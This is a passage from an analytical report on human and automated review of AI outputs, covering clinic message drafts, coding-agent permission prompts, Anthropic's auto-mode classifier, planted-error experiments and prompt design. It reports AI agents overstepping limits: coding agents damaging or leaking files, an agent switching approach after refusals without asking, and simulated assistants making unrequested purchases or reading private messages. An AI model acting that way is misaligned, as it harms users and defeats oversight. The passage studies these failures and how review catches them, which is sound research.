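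None of the four requires evidence that the reviewer catches errors. In California, which comes closest, insurers must periodically review how their software performs, but not how well the physician who signs catches errors. The physician must also consider the patient's own history and circumstances, so signing without reading would break the law, but the signatures alone would not reveal it.

If our clinic built its assistant on Claude, Anthropic's policy would require a qualified person to approve the reply about the missed tablet before it was sent, but not a reply about opening hours.

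### How products choose what to ask about

AI agents take many small actions during a task, so their developers need a rule that software can apply to decide which ones require the user's approval. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the full rule for a Microsoft research prototype of the same name, whose agents browse the web, write code and handle files for a user. Its developers labelled each type of action in advance. Uploading a file is "always irreversible", so the user has to approve it. Scrolling a page is "never irreversible" and needs no approval. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", because the effect depends on the button, so a language model decides whether to ask the user.

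The model is instructed to ask for approval before taking an action that is irreversible, or potentially harmful or impactful. It has to consider whether the action could affect someone's safety or security, would be complex to undo, touches private data or the state of the system, or affects other people. Submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase all need approval, but typing a harmless search query does not. If the model is unsure, it should ask.

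This test covers most of what makes an answer high-stakes, but it omits whether the user could notice an error in time. It also ignores how likely an error is, so an agent that gets 999 out of 1,000 purchases right has to ask as often as one that gets 900 right, which is inconsistent with the decision rule. Because only actions in the "maybe" group go to the model, an action that a developer has labelled "never irreversible" goes ahead even if it is harmful in some other way.

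The test would be of little use to our clinic. Every reply is a message to another person and can't be unread, so answers about opening hours would go to the reviewer along with answers about doses. A trigger for reviewing answers has to depend on what the answer contains.

Magentic-UI can also ask the user for help. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the instruction for this after informally testing the system, and they explain that they have no way to know when an interruption was right. In research on learning to defer, by contrast, each training case comes with a correct answer.

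Many products sort actions into three tiers: proceed, notify and block. In coding agents, the middle tier usually asks for permission rather than just notifying the user. Developers disagree about what belongs in each tier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the default settings of six coding agents. When an agent uses its built-in tools to change a file outside its current project, Cursor allows the change, Claude Code and OpenCode ask the user, and Codex, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot refuse.

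Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode in which a classifier replaces most of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The classifier aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Some blocks are final because the classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Even with auto mode as the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

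### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic published its usage figures in August 2026 to explain the change of default. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

Users do not agree to everything they see. They reject plans more often than commands, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That is plausible, since a plan is written in ordinary language and appears before the work starts. But users also have more reasons to reject a plan. For example, they may prefer another approach. A single command is usually one step in work the user has already requested, so even a careful reader would probably object to fewer commands than plans.

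Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allow any shell command. Many more allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

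These choices affect the 97%, which counts only the prompts that people still saw. If users mainly exempted routine commands, the remaining prompts should have been riskier on average, and a careful user would have rejected more of them. The most impatient users may also have stopped seeing prompts, which would make the remaining reviewers look more attentive than users as a whole. Readers cannot separate these effects using the published figures.

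Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. In sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged, a model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

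This is better evidence than an approval rate because it covers what happened after the click. It still does not compare the two modes fairly, because users chose their own mode and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The sample covered only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use.

### What an approval rate leaves open

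A 97% approval rate is what we would expect from careful people reviewing mostly safe requests. It is also what we would expect from people who barely look. With *p* for the share of requests that are wrong, *d* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-rejection rate, as before, the approval rate is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *d*)

The log contains one number, and the formula has three unknowns. Each row below describes an imaginary reviewer who approves 970 of 1,000 requests:

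| Reviewer | Wrong requests | Wrong requests stopped | Good requests stopped | Wrong requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and makes no mistakes | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 3% at random | 30 | about 1 | about 29 | about 29 |
| Catches only the obvious errors of a worse system | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

If the clinic used the share of approved drafts as its alignment score, all three rows would score 97.

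Auditing a random sample of drafts can put an upper limit on the catch rate. Correct rejections cannot outnumber all rejections, so *p*·*d* is at most 3%, and the catch rate is at most 0.03 / *p*. If pharmacists grade the sample and find that 10% of drafts are wrong, reviewers who stop 3% of drafts are catching at most 30% of the errors. If only 2% are wrong, the limit is above 100% and rules out no catch rate. The clinic would also have to count edited drafts as stopped if the edit corrected an error.

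Approval times give limited evidence of whether a reviewer read a draft carefully. Nobody can read 200 words in two seconds, but a reviewer who takes longer may have been doing something else. A test with planted errors directly measures the share that reviewers catch, and Anthropic ran one with 1,053 paid testers.

### Reports of damage, and what practitioners say they do

Accident reports start from known harm, so they can show how a review failed. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files or had a flaw that could let them do so. Most came from GitHub, where users report software problems. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated impact.

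The researchers judged that user review had contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions had gone through automatically, for instance because the user had turned on "YOLO mode", which allows every action without prompting. In 31, the prompt had not told the user what would happen. A prompt to run *python3 setup.py*, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. A few reports involved both problems.

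These two groups need different remedies. Better wording won't help users who never see the prompt. Those who do see it can read it carefully and still be unable to judge a command if its effects are hidden. Our clinic's reviewer could have the same difficulty if the screen showed the draft about the tablets without the patient's medication list.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to fatigue from hundreds of prompts per session. That may well be right, but the reports are clearer evidence that users turned the prompts off than of why they did. The 105 reports also cannot be turned into a failure rate for human review, because people post about a wiped drive but hardly anyone posts about a prompt that saved one, so the total number of reviews is unknown. The model's mistakes contributed to the incidents in 168 reports and failures in the surrounding software to those in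 218, with many reports in more than one group.

In 40% of the reports with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover data or secrets. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and asks beforehand only about sensitive access. In the decision rule, this lowers *L*, the loss from an error, so fewer actions need a prompt. This safeguard has no real equivalent for medical advice once the patient has acted on it.

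Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

| Survey answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
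| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

The last two rows suggest that many people look harder at requests that seem dangerous and approve familiar ones with less scrutiny. This is a sensible way to handle a long queue, and it could produce a 97% approval rate without much harm. It fails when something dangerous looks familiar, like the *setup.py* prompt or a fluent reply with the wrong dose.

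These are self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and people probably overstate how careful they are. In the same survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, whereas almost half of the interviewees said they understood only partly or not at all. The interviews are more informative about motives. One person had stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another had three hours to deliver some work and planned to test the result without reading anything.

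Salerno and colleagues conclude that developers should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue, habit or a deadline. This applies to any system that learns from clicks. Suppose our clinic's software stopped sending repeat-prescription replies to reviewers after they had approved 200 in a row. That might be reasonable if the reviewers had read all 200. If they had read only the first 20, the software would be ending review based partly on 180 approvals of replies they hadn't read.

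The researchers also mention an earlier finding that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts. The rise to 97% could mean that users pay less attention, that the agent makes fewer bad requests, or that the mix of users and prompts has changed.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it continued with a different approach without asking him. He could not tell whether the new approach was consistent with his refusals. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects a draft about two tablets may object to the number, the medicine, or giving any advice without a phone call. The system needs the reason before it writes another draft.

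### Alerts that check the clinician

Hospitals have kept records of this kind for decades. When a doctor enters a prescription that conflicts with an allergy or another medicine, the software shows a warning that the doctor can override. In a 2006 review of published studies, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians had overridden between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Like the approval rate, these rates don't distinguish doctors who ignore a warning out of habit from those who already know about the interaction and have good reason to accept it.

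Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model in a similar role. The AI checks the clinician, which is the reverse of a confirmation gate. A clinical officer examines the patient and enters notes, a diagnosis and a treatment, and the model (GPT-4o in both studies described here) checks them for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the alerts, which follow the three tiers. Green means no concern. Yellow rings a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing, though the decision remains the clinician's.

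An earlier version ran only when clinicians pressed a button, which they did in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the new version run automatically. Much of the work was deciding what should trigger a red alert. In early tests, the new version gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold but kept missing vital signs red. The developers also removed a loop in which acknowledging one red alert could trigger another.

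Korom and colleagues, who include staff of both Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. GPT-4.1's grades of the same kind of records showed larger reductions of 19% and 22%, so relying on them alone would have made the tool look more effective. The share of visits whose first output was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group during the study, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

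A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate and the notes complete when the clinician had AI help.

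Patient outcomes did not clearly improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. These results are compatible with a modest benefit or none. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might do better.

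The trial also included an expert judgement of each alert, which most override records lack. A panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the model's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. This is far more than the share in which clinicians ignored the advice, so the panel must also have objected to many cases where they followed at least some of it, which a log of overrides alone would not have shown.

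The Penda figures are evidence of how clinicians respond when an AI objects. They do not show that these clinicians would be poor reviewers of AI drafts, or what share of errors a confirmation gate would catch. The clinicians had examined the patient and formed their own view before the alert appeared, whereas a reviewer at a confirmation gate starts from the AI's view.

Patients never saw the tool, and their satisfaction scores did not reflect the improvement in the notes and treatment plans. Among the 826 who completed a survey, the median score was 4.0 in both groups.

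Counting harmed patients instead would be impractical for most clinics because serious events are rare in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting a modest difference in hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

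## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong answers

In two recent experiments, researchers measured how often reviewers caught errors. Physicians reviewed draft replies to patients in one, and software testers approved an agent's commands in the other. Google's researchers planted no errors in their study of the medical system AMIE, but they had other physicians grade each case before and after the review, so the grades show whether the reviewers made the answers better or worse.

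### Physicians and faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care physicians a task much like the one at our clinic. The physicians came from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each received 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which were faulty, and edited and "sent" the replies.

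Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four faults. One draft had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, although nearly all found the drafts helpful. One physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error. The physicians do not seem to have caught severe errors more often, since 15 of the 20 missed the ketoacidosis and at least 13 missed each of the other errors.

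In the blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts, the main fault was an omission. A reviewer who reads only the draft will find nothing wrong with it. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to go back to the patient's message and ask what else the symptoms could mean, which is most of the work of answering from scratch.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per draft must have changed something but left the error in place. A clinic that counted every edited draft as a caught error would have reported a catch rate of 55% to 65% in this experiment, when the real rate was about a third.

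A catch rate of one third still justifies a review in the worked example. If 2% of drafts are wrong and an error costs 1,000 euros, each review prevents about 6.7 euros of harm on average and costs 3.98 euros. But in the experiment, 22% of the drafts were wrong. If physicians catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, the clinic's catch rate could fall below the break-even point of about 20%.

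The estimate is also rough. Twenty physicians each saw four errors, which gave 80 chances to catch one. If those chances were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 44%. The true uncertainty is larger, because some physicians are more careful than others and four errors cannot represent all the mistakes a model makes.

Clinicians in live pilots behaved differently. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in pilots used few drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. Biro and colleagues' results show that frequent editing is weak evidence of safety, but they don't show that physicians usually send AI drafts unread, because a physician at work can ignore a poor draft and write a new reply.

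### Physicians supervising AMIE

Vedadi and colleagues tested AMIE, which withholds individual advice until a physician approves it, on 60 invented cases. Actors played the patients and went through each case three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same restriction. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes and draft messages without knowing who had written them. Another 19 graded the results.

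AMIE kept to the restriction in 90% of cases, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7%) and more often than the early-career physicians (71.7%). The graders found no case in which AMIE had definitely given individual advice. In one borderline case, AMIE suggested that the patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, because only one person rated each conversation, and three raters who had classified messages from earlier conversations agreed 80% of the time.

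The reviewers accepted 93.3% of AMIE's messages, with or without edits. Each review took a physician about 40% less time than a full consultation by text, although the consultation times came from an earlier study, not a parallel group. Reviewing AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because AMIE wrote more.

The graders judged AMIE's diagnosis better after the reviewers edited it in four of the 60 cases and worse in 13 (21.7%). When the reviewers edited the early-career physicians' work, they improved the diagnosis in 12 cases. AMIE's diagnoses were better before editing, which may explain part of the difference. Its first choice was right in 81.7% of cases according to an automated grading, compared with 53.3% for those physicians, so the reviewers had fewer errors to correct and more correct diagnoses that they could make worse.

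Reviewers seem to have been better at checking facts than at improving the diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented or misstated. Their edits also improved AMIE's follow-up plans, but generally made its choice of tests worse.

The reviewers had no training for this task and could not contact the patient, so practice and a better interface might improve their results. The graders may not always have been right, either. In 43.3% of AMIE's cases they objected to how the reviewer had edited the message, and some of those objections may reflect different habits of writing notes. The study also included no planted errors, so it has no catch rate, and the 93.3% is as hard to interpret as the approval rates in the previous section.

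Google and a Boston hospital have since tried AMIE with real patients. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes the study, in which 98 people talked to AMIE before an appointment. This time AMIE suggested possible diagnoses to patients, but a physician watched every conversation live and could interrupt. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety. They noted one invented statement and added a clinical clarification in five cases. These counts cover only what the physicians noticed, so they too leave the catch rate unknown. Libnanews' *AMIE* points out that the result also depends on a professional being there to step in.

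### Testers and dangerous commands

The 13.6% catch rate in the worked example comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

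The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands. Claude Code's auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, or six of 116. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. They probably caught fewer because some commands resembled harmless ones, which made them hard for both the testers and the classifier to detect.

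Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start. Habituation within the session can explain only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

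Developers at work would probably not do as badly, because the testers had no files of their own to lose and faced no consequences for mistakes. Someone paid to complete a coding task may reasonably assume that the environment is safe and the prompts are a formality, while a developer connected to a company's production database has more reason to read them.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and a good result supported a decision it wanted to make. It reports no false-rejection rate for the classifier in this experiment, so the 89% doesn't show how many good commands were blocked. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. These limits probably affect the size of the gap more than its direction, but the percentages may not apply to a clinic's own drafts.

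### Why reviewers miss errors

The physicians' catch rate was more than twice the testers', but the experiments differ in too many ways to say why. The physicians were doing familiar professional work, and more than a fifth of their drafts were wrong. The testers were approving steps in a task they cared about only as a job, and they saw just one dangerous command in a whole session.

Biro and colleagues suggest automation bias as one reason for their results, along with workload and the tendency to read a draft as confirming what one already thinks. Experiments that vary the machine's advice show the bias more directly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study of radiologists reading mammograms who were right about 80% of the time. When a supposed AI gave them a wrong suggestion, their accuracy fell to between 20% and 45%, with a smaller drop among the more experienced. In another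 study it cites, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one.

The reviewers in the AMIE study didn't know which messages came from AMIE, so trust in machines cannot explain why they accepted so many of them. They accepted messages from AMIE and from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the same rate, 93.3%. Perhaps they were willing to accept any draft that looked competent, as AI drafts nearly always do.

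People also ignore good advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestions. After seeing them, they corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses, depending on the physician. They also sometimes replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong suggestion, though the corrections outweighed these losses.

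Reviewers may also miss errors because errors are rare. Biro and colleagues think the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant about the other four, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also lists declining vigilance after repeated accurate outputs among the ways human review fails. If so, catch rates will tend to fall as models improve. Review also prevents less harm when there are fewer errors to catch. If a better model halves the clinic's error rate to 1%, a reviewer who still catches a third of the errors prevents about 3.3 euros of harm per draft, which no longer covers the review's cost of about 4 euros.

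Rarity and habituation are hard to separate in the tester study. A tester who had seen 50 prompts had seen 50 harmless ones, so either the repetition or a growing expectation of safety could have lowered the catch rate. An experiment could separate the two effects by varying the share of dangerous commands while keeping the number of prompts fixed. The difference matters to a clinic because fewer prompts would reduce habituation, while a good trigger would also make errors more common among the drafts reviewers see.

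### When the reviewer is less accurate than the system

A careful reviewer can still make answers worse by knowing less than the system. Suppose reviewers may replace an answer with their own. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's answer is wrong, as before, *r* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer turns into right ones, and *s* the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. Review changes the share of right answers by

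*p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*s*

This is positive only if *r*/*s* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. If the AI is right half the time, reviewers only need to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoil right ones. If it is right 98% of the time, they have to fix wrong answers at more than 49 times the rate at which they spoil right ones.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing physicians with MAI-DxO, its system of several AI agents that ask questions, order tests and arrive at a diagnosis. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives the results. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2% of the time and generalist physicians 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. When an AI is right 83.2% of the time, a reviewer's changes help only if *r* is more than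 about five times *s*.

The study compared MAI-DxO working alone with physicians working alone, and nobody reviewed the AI's answers, so it does not show that physicians would be poor reviewers of MAI-DxO. Spotting a mistake in a finished diagnosis can be much easier than reaching the diagnosis. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* adds that the researchers used selected cases and simulated written exchanges, and did not measure what happened to patients.

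Meta-analyses of human and AI teams offer more direct evidence. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pools 1,955 comparisons and finds that people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the team did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The same researchers had found a loss of 0.23 standard deviations in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from that work in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the person alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

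These averages cover very different results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the 2024 findings as showing that teams typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and better than either alone when the person was stronger. Teamwork reduced performance on decisions and improved it on creating content. A gate involves both kinds of task, since approving a draft is a decision and rewriting it is closer to creating content.

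The averages also cannot show whether a gate is worthwhile, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally, while stopping a good reply costs the clinic far less than sending a wrong one. In the worked example with a catch rate of 60% and a false-rejection rate of 5%, 980 of 1,000 drafts are right, so without review the clinic handles 980 correctly. With review, it sends 931 good drafts and stops 12 wrong ones, for a total of 943 handled correctly. Review therefore lowers accuracy from 98% to 94.3%, but it produces a net gain of about 8,000 euros.

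This argument is strongest for reviewers who can only stop a draft or send it back. A reviewer who replaces a right dose with a wrong one causes the full loss from an error. The AMIE results are a warning about such changes, since reviewers there could rewrite the diagnosis. A clinic could reduce the risk by letting reviewers fix facts but asking for a second opinion before they change a diagnosis or dose.

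Physicians also still do better than AI on some tasks. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes a simulation of 120 telemedicine visits in which experienced doctors did better than Google's newer medical system, especially at identifying critical warning signs. On 600 questions about medicines, however, the system scored 73.3% and primary care doctors with reference books scored 61.3%. Our clinic might therefore gain more from having physicians look for urgent symptoms in patients' messages than from having them check doses, which a pharmacist or a drug database would check better.

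### Whether software should replace routine approval

The tester study is the most direct support for replacing routine human approval with an automated reviewer. The classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, was not subject to fatigue, and missed almost nothing that the testers caught. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted the conclusion in a blog post the day after Anthropic published its figures, agreeing that people who have to approve every few steps will not keep an agent safe. He also noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and said he preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Restricting access in this way would limit the loss from an error by either a human or an automated reviewer.

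The case for replacing human reviewers with automated ones is weaker for medical answers. Biro and colleagues show that physicians miss many errors, but they did not test an automated reviewer on the same drafts. The AMIE study shows that physicians can make good diagnoses worse but also correct invented details. No result cited here measures how often an automated reviewer catches errors in replies to patients.

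One argument for keeping a person in the process is accountability. Vedadi and colleagues designed their system around the requirement that a licensed professional remain responsible for decisions about a patient's care. Catch rates cannot refute this argument, because it concerns who must answer for the advice, not how often the advice is wrong. A patient who takes a double dose on a clinic's instructions can complain about a physician, who may have to explain the decision and could lose a licence, but she has no comparable recourse against a classifier.

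The experiments weaken the assumption that accountability makes people good reviewers. Vedadi and colleagues told their reviewers to act as if they would be responsible for the patient's outcome, and the edits still lowered diagnostic quality more often than they raised it. A physician who signs every reply but catches a third of the errors is accountable for the rest, with little chance of preventing them. Where the law allows, a clinic could instead make a physician responsible for the whole arrangement, including the trigger, the automated reviewer and the audits. The physician would then be accountable for decisions they have time to consider.

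Consent is a separate argument, and none of the three experiments measured what patients or users would agree to. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, writes that he had already chosen auto mode, knew what it did and accepted the blame if it went wrong. A default also applies to people who never thought about it. Similarly, a patient who assumes that a clinician has read her reply has not agreed to a check by software, even if the software is better at it. The clinic can tell her that software does the check and let her ask for a person instead. TechTarget quotes Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at an institute of the Boston hospital that tried AMIE, as saying that research suggests patients' trust in medical AI comes from their relationships with human providers. If so, some patients would probably ask for a person.

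An automated reviewer may share the errors of the system it checks. Two language models trained on similar text could make the same mistake about a medicine, and the second would then approve the first one's answer. Suppose the clinic's assistant writes 20 wrong drafts, and eight of them result from errors that the reviewer shares. The reviewer can then catch at most 12 of the 20, or 60%.

This is plausible, given how consistently a single model can repeat its own mistakes across samples, but those results concern one model, not a pair. The tester study can't settle the question because researchers planted the dangerous commands, rather than the agent proposing them out of a mistaken belief. The study does show that a person and a classifier can miss the same things, so a human reviewer's errors aren't fully independent either. A better test would use wrong drafts that a model had produced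 in normal use, have pharmacists identify the errors, and compare how many a second model and a group of physicians caught.

Organisations can also use both kinds of review, with software checking everything and people checking the cases where an error would be worst. The decision rule gives a rough idea of which cases people should check. Suppose an automated reviewer catches 89% of the clinic's wrong drafts, costs nothing and never stops a good one. The error rate among the remaining drafts falls from 2% to about 0.22%. Asking a person who catches 60% of those errors is then worthwhile only if an error would cost about 3,000 euros or more, compared with about 330 euros without the automated check. If the person catches only 5%, as the testers did with commands the classifier had allowed, an error would have to cost about 35,000 euros.

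By that calculation, the clinic would stop asking physicians to approve most routine replies and reserve their review for cases like a child's dose. But the result depends on the 89% figure, which Anthropic measured on planted computer commands. If the automated reviewer caught only half of the wrong drafts, because it made the same mistakes as the assistant, about 1% of the remaining drafts would be wrong. It would then be worth asking a person who catches 60% of errors whenever an error would cost more than about 660 euros, as the ordinary medication errors in the worked example would.

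## Experiments on the design of confirmation prompts

A clinic that keeps human reviewers has to decide what they see and what they must do before a draft goes out. Researchers have compared several designs, mostly with volunteers or paid online participants in short sessions. The results can help a clinic choose between designs, but not predict what share of errors its own staff will catch.

### What the prompt shows

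An agent's next step can look harmless when the problem lies in what it did earlier. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called *report.csv*. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four ways of displaying requests to approve an AI agent's actions. They assigned 20 of their 80 volunteers to each display, and every volunteer approved or denied 12 requests, half of them for actions that broke the user's instructions. The simplest display gave a short description of the action, and another added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A fuller one also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of the agent's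 steps.

The last display contained the same facts as the log but organized them around what the pending step would do. It quoted the instruction, listed the exact action, and showed just above the buttons what the file was made from and who would receive it. Reviewers could open the log entries supporting that information. The display did not indicate whether the action broke the instruction.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
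|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the evidence. Arranging it around the consequence had a less certain effect. After adjustment, reviewers with the consequence display approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The gain in comprehension could also be zero. The time saving of about 5 seconds per decision is better supported, though its interval only just excludes zero. Where a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers with either display approved 7 of 30.

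More evidence also takes longer to read, and reviewers who had it rejected slightly more legitimate requests. The decision rule can weigh these effects if we apply the rates in the table to the clinic's worked example and assume that the 3-euro cost of a review with the short description rises in proportion to the time taken. The net gain per draft would then be about 4.4 euros with the short description, 5.1 with exact details, 3.9 with the log and 6.3 with the consequence display. On these figures, a clinic that put the whole patient record next to each draft could be slightly worse off than one that showed very little, while a clinic that picked out the relevant lines would gain. The catch rates are probably too high for a clinic because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe.

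Reviewers depend on whoever or whatever picks out those lines. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias that the display is meant to reduce. They propose testing whether reviewers notice deliberately wrong summaries. A clinic could do this by planting its own errors.

### Deciding in advance or case by case

Designers can also make some prompts unnecessary. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial AI agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they could not inspect and had little control over. Rules that a user sets once, before the agent starts, seem like a good compromise.

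*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for its assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, which means they went beyond the request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 approved or denied every action. Another 44 decided only on the actions that a model passed to them, which included all seven overreaching ones. The remaining 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

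The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The standing-rules group had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they were still prompted for most decisions. They approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about. Their "never" rules blocked 31 other overreach actions, and their "allow" rules let 15 through.

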